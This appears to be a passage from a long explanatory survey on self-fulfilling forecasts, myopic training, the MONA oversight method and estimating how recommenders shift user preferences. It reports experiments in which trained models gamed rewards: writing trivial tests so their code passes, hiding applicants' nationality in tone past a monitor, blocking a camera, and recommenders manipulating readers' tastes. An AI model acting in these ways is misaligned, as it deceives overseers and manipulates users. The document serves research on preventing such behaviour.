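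Retraining can also fail to settle on a forecast. Suppose drivers avoid roads they expect to be full, so that a forecast of p for a traffic jam leads to a jam with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 80% produces jams 20% of the time, the next forecast of 20% produces jams 80% of the time, and the forecasts alternate for ever. If each update instead moves the forecast only a quarter of the way towards the observed frequency, it goes from 80% to 65% and then 57.5%, and approaches the accurate forecast of 50%. *Repeated gradient descent* takes small steps like these. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it converges to a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence there is weak enough and the steps are small enough.

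The bank forecaster's starting estimate, the size of its updates and depositors' reactions determine which fixed point it reaches. A model trained on historical records, in which runs are rare, would probably start with a low estimate and settle at 10%. If a rumour later pushed its estimate above 60%, retraining would take it to 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximizing the score. The forecasts are honest, and nothing selects fixed points for being predictable. An operator could also restrict the system to questions with one acceptable fixed point. But an honest forecast can still cause a bank to fail, and the operator would need to know a good deal about f to tell in advance which questions are safe.

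The same distinction appears in online learning theory, which measures a forecaster by its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best alternative. If the alternative is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's announcements caused, the forecaster can keep its regret low only by being accurate. Low regret requires the performative optimum if the alternative is instead scored on the outcomes that the alternative's own announcements would have caused.

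### Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored these possibilities in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In it, developers use something like gradient descent to train a machine that predicts whatever its users ask about. The characters argue over whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician points out that the learning process might never find a self-fulfilling prophecy and could cycle instead, as the traffic forecasts do.

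The forum user John_Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would treat that device like any other object and would need special code to identify it as itself. It also couldn't take its answer into account while still computing it.

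Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the thing that makes them. Maxwell countered that training data is rarely about the model being trained. He suggested that a file-compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code.

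Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the answer depends on whether the machine's predictions affect the events that training later scores. If they do, models that find fixed points will look more accurate, and training will select them. If the machine learns only from data it can't affect, and its makers then freeze it, he agreed that it probably won't behave this way. This seems right, and if so, whether training continues after deployment matters more than the machine's self-awareness.

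In a comment, Demski describes a loop that requires no self-awareness. Someone often asks the machine what she will do next, and often does what it predicts. At first it predicts her as it would anyone else. Its answers make her a little more regular, it learns the new pattern, and its next answers make her more regular still. They eventually reach a fixed point, though neither is searching for one. Demski adds that a predictor able to anticipate this process would jump ahead to later stages, so more of the convergence would happen inside the machine. Maxwell later conceded, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, that a machine that models itself only from the outside could still make self-fulfilling prophecies if its model of the world includes highly accurate predictors.

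### Shifts that nothing rewards

The person in Demski's example changes even though the machine gets no reward for changing her. Krueger and colleagues note that such accidents can still happen when an incentive is hidden.

A small calculation shows how large such a shift could be. Suppose a reader clicks on 34% of the football stories she sees, 33% of the politics stories and 33% of the cooking stories, and that each story she sees moves her interest in its topic 1% of the way towards 100% and shrinks her other interests in proportion. A recommender that maximizes the next click shows her football on every visit. Her interest in football is 76% after 100 visits and 91% after 200.

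Each recommendation was the best one for the immediate click. A far-sighted recommender would have shown her the same stories, so you couldn't tell from her history whether she had been using that or a myopic one. The direction of the change is also close to arbitrary. If the recommender had shown her one politics story by mistake on her first visit, politics would have been slightly ahead, and she would have ended up a politics reader instead.

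The site could avoid the drift by picking stories at random in proportion to her interests. A topic with share x then gains 1% of (1 − x) with probability x and loses 1% of x with probability 1 − x, so its share stays the same on average, though individual readers' interests would still shift by chance. At the start, the site would lose less than one click per hundred visits by doing this. But a myopic recommender would never learn to do it, because showing football always gets slightly more clicks today.

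The drift in this example follows from the assumed rule about interests, as it did on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Neither example shows how quickly real interests respond to exposure, but they do establish that the absence of an incentive does not limit how large the shift can be.

Myopia can make matters worse. Suppose a lurid story wins an extra click today but disgusts the reader so much that she leaves the site within a month. A far-sighted recommender would avoid the story because it loses clicks overall. A myopic one shows it, because myopia removes the incentive to avoid harmful shifts as well as the incentive to cause them.

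### Foresight inside a myopic objective

Large language models complicate the idea of myopic training in another way. Their basic training scores them on predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that already exists. The 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this seemingly short-sighted objective doesn't produce short-sighted computation.

One reason is that considering what might happen later can help a model predict what comes next. To predict the next move in a chess game between good players, a model has to work out what might happen several moves later. It can learn to do this without any reward for later tokens.

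The other reason is that these models are transformers. A transformer computes intermediate results at each position in a text, and a mechanism called attention makes them available to the computation at later positions. Training adds up the errors over the whole passage and adjusts every computation that contributed to them, so an error at the fiftieth token also changes the computation at the tenth. The model therefore learns to compute results at the tenth token that will be useful later. If its capacity is limited, this may make its prediction of the eleventh token less accurate.

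The essay cites research on how language models recall facts. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it begins retrieving information such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is" and doesn't depend on that information.

Researchers can remove this effect by placing stop-gradients in the attention layers, which prevents later errors from adjusting earlier computation. At Conjecture, an AI safety company, the essay's author and others trained four ordinary and four modified models, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The modification reduced performance only a little in the smallest model and more in the larger ones. The essay gives no figures and calls the experiments preliminary, so they are weak evidence about how much performance is lost.

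Preparing for later tokens is different from making them easier to predict. A commenter on the essay separates the two with a small model that has a shared part f, which takes an input x, and two output parts, g₁ and g₂. g₁ predicts z₁ from f's output, and g₂ predicts z₂ from f's output and the true value of z₁. Training adjusts f for both predictions, so it may reduce accuracy on z₁ to improve accuracy on z₂, which is the foresight the essay describes.

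Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, and hard to predict otherwise. A model that could steer would predict z₁ = 0 more often to make its second task easier. Training doesn't reward this, because g₂ receives the true z₁ regardless of what g₁ predicted. For the same reason, it doesn't reward g₁ for encoding information for g₂ in its answer, such as useful numbers in the distant decimal places.

So next-token training on text that people have already written produces foresight without an incentive for ADS. The training is consequence-blind because no prediction can change the data. This no longer fully holds when developers train models on text that language models have written or influenced. According to the essay, it is unclear what happens then.

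Myopic training also may not produce myopic reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode but takes away 10 in the next. Myopic training rewards pressing it. But an agent might reason that its predecessors think as it does, so if it refrains, they probably refrained too. The agent would then be 9 points better off than if they had all pressed the button.

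An agent that doesn't know what time it is may also refrain from pressing the button. Suppose pressing it takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance it is past that step expects to lose by pressing, even though it counts only its own immediate reward.

These thought experiments involve agents that reason explicitly about reward, which are very different from a click predictor. A commenter on the essay argues that policy-gradient training would teach such agents to take the immediate reward if the training includes similar situations. Selection among whole policies could teach them to forgo it, which fits the results with population-based training.

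### Combining myopia with an overseer's foresight

A purely myopic system can't learn to do anything useful whose benefit comes later, unless something else supplies the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose getting it from an overseer. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), scores each action a in a state s by the sum

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

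The first term is the immediate reward. The second, the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent can then learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. The difference was that ordinary training also credited each step with the rewards that followed it.

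In the first environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program was scored on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Like the recommender, it had an incentive to use its first output to make its later task easier. The model trained this way got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held over ten runs of each method.

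The second environment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it, and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the correct decision agreed with nationality every time and with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet hardly ever triggered the monitor. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as is possible without it.

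To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's didn't change. The ordinary model had learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but called for "careful consideration" when an otherwise identical applicant was English.

The model may not have learned this to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it rewarded mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden coordination between two steps, but it is weaker evidence about the monitor's role.

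The third environment was a simple grid in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can score with both boxes. The researchers varied the number of future steps considered in training (the horizon) and the accuracy of the approval. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent behaved as intended, but agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

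### What the approval may depend on

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each rewritten application on whether a frozen copy of the decision model made the right decision when given it. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because this improved the frozen copy's decisions.

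The safest form of approval is based on whether an action would help the overseer if she finished the task herself, but it limits the agent to plans she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for her to judge how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. She could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but this has its own risks. In the loan task, for example, traders might notice the hidden signal, foresee a high reward and bid up the approval, and the overseer would never learn why.

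On a news site, the immediate reward could be a click, and the approval could be an editor's judgment of whether a recommendation will serve the reader well over the coming weeks. If the site replaced the editor with a model trained to predict who will still be visiting in a month, the approval would again give the recommender an incentive to form habits in readers. This is an extrapolation, since none of the experiments involved a recommender.

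Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA, almost by definition, earns less measured reward than ordinary training, and that it won't find good strategies whose value its overseer can't see beforehand. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They propose MONA mainly for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for present systems, because they think closer monitoring is enough for those.

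MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. An agent still has an incentive to sway the overseer's judgment of its current action because, as with the forecaster, the action affects its own score. Designers can make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate properly, but a single step can still be a paragraph that persuades the overseer.

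### Removing, hiding and preventing

To remove the incentive completely, a designer has to ensure that no process that uses the score can gain from influencing the data, over any length of time. Supervised learning on i.i.d. data meets this condition. The newspaper could come close by scoring its forecaster only on forecasts that it keeps secret until the bank's fate is known. An outer loop that used only those scores would have no influence to exploit. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on prediction systems took a similar approach, asking for forecasts of events that the forecasts can't influence.

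Myopic training keeps the learner from being credited with the gain from influence, though the gain itself remains. This protection is useful and often much easier to achieve than keeping outputs secret, which would defeat the purpose of most forecasts and is impossible for a recommender. But engineers have to preserve this protection whenever they change the length of a step, the update rule or the way they choose between versions.

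Neither approach prevents the shift. A recommender trained on old logs and then frozen has no incentive to change anyone, but it would still turn the reader with a one-point preference for football into a football fan. To prevent that, the site would have to limit the change in her interests directly, which would require an estimate of how they would have developed without the recommender.

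## Estimating and penalizing the preference shifts a recommender causes

Before a site launches a new recommender, it could try to predict how its readers' preferences would change with the recommender and how they would change without it. Logs of past clicks show neither directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use such logs to estimate both, then penalize a recommender during training if the two differ. This is the study Russell co-wrote after *Human Compatible*.

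Engagement metrics don't measure how a recommender shifts users' preferences, so a company that chooses a recommender by its engagement is also choosing how to influence its users, usually without checking what that influence is.

### Hidden preferences and visible choices

Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, the vector u_t, and each item as a vector x of the same length. The value the user gets from an item is the product u_t · x, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the first entry stands for football and the second for politics, a user at (1, 0) gets a value of 1 from a football story at (1, 0) and 0 from a politics story at (0, 1).

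At each step the recommender shows the user a list of items, called a *slate*, and she picks one. Her internal state then changes. This state includes her preferences and anything else that affects how they develop, such as what she expects to be shown next. The recommender has data only on the slates and her picks.

To get from picks to preferences, the method needs a *choice model*, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the logit model from economics:

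P(pick x) is proportional to (share of x in the slate) · e^(β x·u).

The number β sets how consistently people follow their preferences. If a slate has equal amounts of football and politics, the user at (1, 0) picks football 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% when β = 4. If football makes up only a fifth of the slate and β = 1, she picks it about 40% of the time. A user who clicks on politics most of the time may therefore still prefer football, and the formula accounts for this.

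### Learning how preferences move

The estimator is a small transformer that takes a user's past slates and picks as input. It outputs a belief about her next preferences, meaning a probability for each possible preference vector. The choice model converts this belief and the next slate into a probability for each item, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the item she picked. The training data doesn't include preferences, so the network learns to output beliefs that would explain the picks.

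For example, the network might assign a 70% probability to the user being a football fan at (1, 0) and 30% to her being a politics fan at (0, 1). With an even slate and β = 1, it predicts she'll pick football 59% of the time.

Once trained, the network can simulate a recommender that the company has never deployed:

1. The network reads the user's history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
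2. The new recommender reads the same history and produces a slate.
3. The simulation draws a pick from the probabilities that the belief and the slate imply.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to the history and goes back to the first step.

Averaging over many simulated futures gives an estimate of where the recommender would take this user, and averaging over users gives the overall trend.

This procedure starts from users' current preferences, which an earlier recommender may already have changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices. The other starts from that estimate and predicts how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender. No log contains the same person's history under two recommenders, so this second network is trained to reconstruct the histories that did happen.

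### The two reference courses

The estimates show how preferences would move, but a company also needs to decide which movements are a problem. Carroll and colleagues name a few courses that preferences could take which they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They don't try to define bad shifts directly.

In the first reference course, the user keeps her initial preferences. The paper calls this proposal very crude because people change for many good reasons.

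The second is meant to allow for such change. Ideally, it would be how someone's preferences would change if she could see everything on offer, take it all in, and choose for herself. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user whose slates come from a random recommender, which at least isn't optimizing for anything. They call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

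### The distance and the penalty

To compare the course a recommender causes with a safe one, Carroll and colleagues ask how much the user would have valued her picks if her preferences had followed the safe course. The distance is

D = Σ over t of E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item she picks under the recommender, u_t is her preference vector at that point and u_t^safe is what the vector would have been on the safe course.

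Suppose a recommender shifts a user's preferences from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then shows her a politics story, (0, 1), which she picks. Her engagement is 1 under her current preferences but would be 0 under her initial ones, so this step adds 1 to the distance from her initial preferences. Under a metric that measures only engagement, the step would score 1, a complete success.

D depends on what the user picks as well as on how far her preferences have moved, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. If the same user picks a story that is equally about football and politics, at (0.71, 0.71), the story scores 0.71 under either set of preferences, so D is zero even though her preferences have turned by ninety degrees. If she picks a football story, D is −1. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace D.

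The recommender's training objective is its total engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Write E for engagement by present preferences, E₀ for engagement by initial preferences and E_n for engagement by natural ones. Then

E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − E_n) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂E_n.

In the experiments, all three kinds of engagement have equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3), so the recommender maximizes E + E₀ + E_n.

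If the football fan would have stayed at (1, 0) under a random feed, a recommender scores 3 per step by leaving her there and getting her to pick football, but only 1 by moving her to (0, 1) and getting her to pick politics. The objective therefore removes the reward for moving her. But if she has already moved, for whatever reason, picking football scores 2 and picking politics still scores only 1, so the recommender gains by getting her to pick football stories she no longer cares for.

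(The paper's pseudocode for generating training data adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would reward the shifts. The equations have the correct sign.)

### Users who are worth more when they are predictable

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because checking the estimates required knowing the users' true preferences. Preferences and items are points on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preferences. The site has equal amounts of content at every angle. Users' preferences start at around 130°.

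The simulated users change according to a theory published in 2021 by the economist Douglas Bernheim and others, in which people adopt preferences that suit their circumstances. Each user leans towards preferences that she expects to be easy to satisfy, but gives a weight of 0.9 to how she would judge the outcome by her present preferences. She also expects future slates to exaggerate the current one. If a slate is 60% football and 40% politics, she expects later ones to be 77% football. A recommender can therefore shift her preferences towards a topic by showing slates dominated by it, because she then expects a taste for that topic to be easy to satisfy.

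β, which sets how consistently users choose, varies around the circle. It peaks at 1 for preferences near 80° and at 4 for preferences near 270°. By the choice formula, a user at 270° gets an average value of 0.86 from each pick out of an evenly mixed slate, while one at 80° gets only 0.45. The user at 270° gets more because she picks what she likes more reliably, not because she enjoys any single item more. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up to give recommenders an incentive to make users more predictable. They therefore assumed the premise of Russell's argument, that some preferences come with more predictable behaviour.

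The logs for training and checking the estimator contained 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each. Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of 0 for the myopic ones and 0.99 for the long-horizon ones. In the first set of results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores are calculated from the users' true preferences. Each score is the total over a trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

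| Recommender | Engagement by present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Under a random feed, users' preferences drifted from 130° towards 80°. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender moved them in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one region of the circle. This raised engagement by nearly a third over the myopic recommender, but users got no value from their choices when judged by their initial preferences, and would have disliked them when judged by their natural preferences. The myopic recommender also shifted preferences in this direction, but much less, and it had no incentive to do so.

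With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both reference courses. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight. Engagement was only 8% lower than with the myopic recommender, but it was 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon one, a drop few companies would consider slight.

The penalized long-horizon recommender also served users better when judged by their initial preferences (6.21) than by their preferences at the time (5.28). Its distance from the initial preferences is therefore negative, as when the former football fan picks football. The penalty kept the recommender from pulling users away from their initial preferences, and it also favoured picks that suited those preferences.

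The penalized myopic recommender got more engagement than the unpenalized one, which is odd because the unpenalized one was trained on engagement alone. A myopic recommender doesn't plan for how users' preferences will change, so the penalty may have led, by luck, to users who were easier to satisfy later. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of the penalized myopic systems somewhat arbitrary.

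The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum in the last column, so their higher scores mainly confirm that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues argue that the sum is a better proxy for what users value than engagement alone, and they describe using it as hedging their bets. Their plots also show the penalized long-horizon recommender keeping users' preferences nearer to both references, but success in the plots is still measured against those references. An independent test would need other evidence of what is good for users, which the simulation doesn't contain.

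### When the company has only the estimates

A real company doesn't know its users' preferences or how they change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with the learned user model in place of the simulated users. They first used the model to score the long-horizon recommenders, then to train them as well.

| Long-horizon recommender | Trained on | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
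| Unpenalized | Simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized | Simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized | Learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized | Learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The true score of 15.52 is encouraging. A recommender trained only on the learned model did almost as well with the users as one trained on them directly, though the design did not guarantee this.

The estimates also correctly put both penalized recommenders well ahead of both unpenalized ones. But they reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders, making the one trained on the learned model look better than it is relative to the other. Carroll and colleagues' conclusion that the estimates preserve the ranking is therefore not true of this pair. The difference is small, though larger than the standard errors of under 0.1, and is in the direction one would expect if training had exploited the learned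 model's mistakes.

The larger problem is that the estimates are too high for the worst recommenders. The unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model has a true score of 3.36 but an estimated score of 7.17, more than twice as high. Nearly all of this error comes from estimating engagement by natural preferences, the ones users would have developed under a random feed. The estimate for that component is 1.48, while the true value is −1.83. The estimate for engagement by present preferences is 6.49, very close to the true 6.40.

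This case weakens one of the paper's reassurances. Carroll and colleagues suggest that, although nobody can observe real preferences, a company can gain confidence in the model by checking that it predicts behaviour. Here the model predicted engagement accurately, but the part of the estimate meant to reveal manipulation had the wrong sign.

A company could also misjudge how much engagement the penalty would lose. Among the recommenders trained on the simulated users, the penalty actually lowers engagement by 2.21. The estimated loss is 0.16, because the estimator underestimates how much engagement the unpenalized recommender gets by shifting users' preferences.

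These errors most likely arose because the unpenalized recommenders led users into situations that are rare in the logs. A model trained on what people did under old recommenders has to extrapolate to what they would do under a very different one, and a recommender that manipulates people may be very different. The estimates were much better for the penalized recommenders, which kept users closer to situations that are common in the logs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and hope that real companies will have logs from many different recommenders.

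Carroll and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted how preferences would drift under a random recommender, for which it had no training data. Their logs made this test fairly easy, because half of the trajectories came from a recommender that showed the random recommender's evenly mixed slate 80% of the time. If that recommender chose independently at each step, about one in nine of its trajectories contained only that slate, or about 400 of the 7,500 trajectories used for training. They say they meant the logs to represent a site whose past recommenders resemble the random one, but few commercial sites have ever shown people an almost random feed.

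A company could also use the estimator to change people's preferences on purpose, because it shows how the site's own choices change people. Without the penalty, training on the learned model produced a recommender that got more engagement than the myopic one and the lowest true sum in the experiment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) respond to a similar worry about their own paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by arguing that influencing people on purpose is already easy, because a company can just reward a system for the outcome it wants. Avoiding unwanted influence is harder, and they think it requires a model of how people change.

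### What clicks leave open

The method works only if the choice model is roughly right. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption is close to unavoidable. Standard algorithms can simultaneously learn how a hidden state changes and how it produces behaviour, but the one Carroll and colleagues consider works only if the state changes linearly and its number of dimensions is known. They expect neither condition to hold for people. They add that earlier simulations of preference shift, including the one by Krueger and colleagues, relied on much stronger assumptions, because the researchers specified by hand how preferences change.

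They also tested a choice model with the wrong values of β. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the error in β was moderate and got worse as it grew. The wrong model also predicted users' picks less accurately, so a company could compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts best.

This comparison can't detect errors that leave the predictions unchanged. In the choice formula, β and the preferences appear only as a product. Someone who values football 1 point above politics and has a β of 2 picks football from an even slate 88% of the time, and so does someone who values it 2 points above politics and has a β of 1. If a reader starts clicking on football more reliably, she may like it more, or she may just be choosing less erratically. Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length of every preference vector and giving the estimator the value of β at each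 point on the circle. The operator of a real site has neither piece of information, so they can't tell whether the recommender changed how much she likes football or how consistently she chooses what she likes.

Another ambiguity Carroll and colleagues discuss is that different beliefs can imply the same picks. The network's 59% forecast for football came from a belief that the user was probably a football fan and possibly a politics fan. Certainty that she mildly prefers football would give the same forecast for that slate. In their experiments the network still recovered good beliefs, apparently because its output was a mixture of bell curves around a circle, which is where they knew the true preferences lay.

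Real users also choose items for reasons that the logit model leaves out. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an experiment with music recommendations in which people adapted their choices to influence what the algorithm would show them later. Almost half of the participants said they do this in real life. If someone enjoys celebrity gossip but skips it to keep it out of her feed, the choice model will represent her as disliking it. If she later stops skipping it, the estimator will wrongly record a change in her taste.

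People also choose among things they haven't tried, so their choices depend on what they expect. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) collects users' opinions of films they have not seen, and cites a field experiment in which recommendations changed such opinions, which predicted what people watched. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) shows in theory how a consumer's fixed tastes can appear to shift while she is finding out what she likes. She learns fastest if she tries goods one at a time. If a site always shows her the same kinds of goods together, she learns little from each new experience.

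The recommender may also do the learning. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a large short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. The platform boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for randomly selected users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and their engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

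Luo and colleagues think people already had a taste for celebrity videos before they saw the clips, though an obvious alternative is that the clips created it. In their account, the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and the campaign produced the missing data. To separate this explanation from persuasion or novelty, they compared users with more and less earlier exposure to such content and traced how the feeds changed afterwards. Most sites' logs contain no such experiment. If a user's slates have never included a celebrity clip, we can't tell from her earlier picks whether she would have liked one, so an estimate of her initial preferences has to rely on patterns in other people's data.

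Carroll and colleagues use "preferences" to mean only whatever lies behind a person's behaviour at a given moment, and they list this among the method's limits. The definition groups together changes in taste, knowledge and tactics, and the penalty treats them all alike. A recommender that introduced someone to a subject she turned out to love could receive the same penalty as one that gradually weakened her interests.

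### Later estimators and real data

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of how preferences change into those taken from existing literature and those learned from data, and puts Carroll and colleagues' method in the second group.

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), by Mihaela Curmei, Hadfield-Menell and others, borrows from psychology. It builds models from known effects, including mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often. In the research on advertising and audiovisual content that it draws on, each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. A simulation using the first figure would produce shifts almost seven times as fast as one using the second, which is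 a good argument for learning the dynamics from a site's own users.

Some later estimators do use real records. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks changes in readers' preferences in a book dataset. The estimated preferences changed sharply for a reader whose mix of genres changed sharply, and stayed steady for a reader whose mix was steady. When the researchers swapped the features of two users, one received more literary fiction and the other more textbooks, each matching the other user's tastes. These checks show that the estimates follow what people read, but not what caused a change or how the same reader would have developed under another recommender, which is what the penalty requires.

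*Treatment Effect Estimation for User Interest Exploration on Recommender Systems* (2024) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It treats the share of the feed that a category gets like the dose of a drug, and estimates how users respond to different doses. A site could use this method to study its influence on users without assuming any hidden preferences, but the paper's stated purpose is to find the allocation that raises click rates and satisfaction.

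*Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a learner can recover each hidden preference variable up to a transformation of that variable alone. To recover n variables, the learner needs data covering 2n + 1 different structures of the users' social network. This improves on assuming that the estimates are correct, but it may not be enough to calculate the distance D. If the method recovers the football entry on a stretched scale, every product u · x changes, and so does the comparison between present and safe preferences.

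*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), a tutorial in control theory, uses changing preferences as an example of a system whose measurements depend on the product of a hidden state and an input, just as engagement depends on u · x. It studies how to learn the behaviour of systems of this general kind from a single run of inputs and outputs, which for a recommender would be one user's history. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) shows in a model how maximizing clicks can shift preferences towards harmful content, but leaves open what happens when a site has to learn its users' profiles from data.

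Many researchers still rely on simulated people. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) calls simulation the primary method for studying long-term feedback when online experiments aren't feasible. Its simulated users are language models with a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what they have seen. *PersonaAct* (2026) argues that most such simulations rely too much on text and on a single fixed prompt, and so miss the images and sound that matter on short-video sites. It builds its personas from richer data and refines them step by step. Even if a simulated user clicks like a person today, its preferences may not change like a person's over several months, and estimates of preference shift depend on that change.

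Carroll and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still left work with real human data for the future. An experiment at Netflix shows how part of such a test could work. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fits a choice model to users' behaviour and checks it against a randomized trial with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of everything else. Such a trial can show whether a choice model correctly predicts how people respond when a recommender changes what it shows them.

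To test for a change in preferences, a company could give randomly selected groups different feeds for several weeks, then show everyone the same slates and compare what they pick. Any remaining difference would be due to changes in the users' tastes or in what they know. The sleep campaign didn't allow this comparison, because the recommender had learned from the campaign and kept showing the two groups different things.

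### Whether a random feed is natural

Even with a perfect estimator, designers would still have to choose a reference against which to measure preference shifts. A random feed isn't optimized for any goal, but what it exposes people to still depends on the site's catalogue.

In the earlier drift example, a click-maximizing recommender raised a reader's interest in football from 34% to 76% in 100 visits, while a feed that matched her interests left it unchanged on average. If only 5% of the site's stories are about football, a random feed would lower her interest to an average of about 16% over the same period. Measured against the random feed, the matching feed counts as having caused a shift, although it is the only one of the three that doesn't change her interest on average.

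Carroll and colleagues present the random feed as an approximation to having no recommender, and don't claim that their safe shifts are complete. They accept that a cautious method will sometimes penalize harmless recommenders. This defence works when the reference is too narrow, but not when the reference itself is bad. If most uploads on a video site are lurid, a random feed will be mostly lurid too, and the penalty would push the recommender towards whatever people come to like after weeks of watching it.

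In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues concede that it is hard in practice to say what a system's inaction would be, and they recommend extra caution about influence where this is especially hard. They also note that using natural shifts as the reference can still reward unwanted influence. On a commercial site, the company also decides what goes into the catalogue, so it can change what counts as natural under its own penalty by changing what it publishes.

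## Objectives designed not to reward influence on preferences

A designer can remove the reward for causing a shift of any size, instead of choosing a reference and penalizing departures from it. The designer then has to find every way that changing a user could raise the system's score.

### Tracing the routes to the reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) traces these routes with causal influence diagrams, which Farquhar and colleagues later used in their proof about MONA. In these graphs, an arrow from node A to node B means that A directly affects B. Decision nodes are the system's choices, utility nodes are what training maximizes, and structure nodes are everything else, such as a user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses.

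In their diagram of a recommender, the system uses a model of the user's original opinions to choose posts. The posts affect her clicks both directly and by influencing her later opinions.

The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a node if its score depends on how its decision affects that node. To check this for a user's opinions, we can ask whether her expected clicks would change if she saw the apolitical posts the system actually chose but had the opinions she would have formed after seeing political ones. If they would change under every optimal policy, the system has the incentive.

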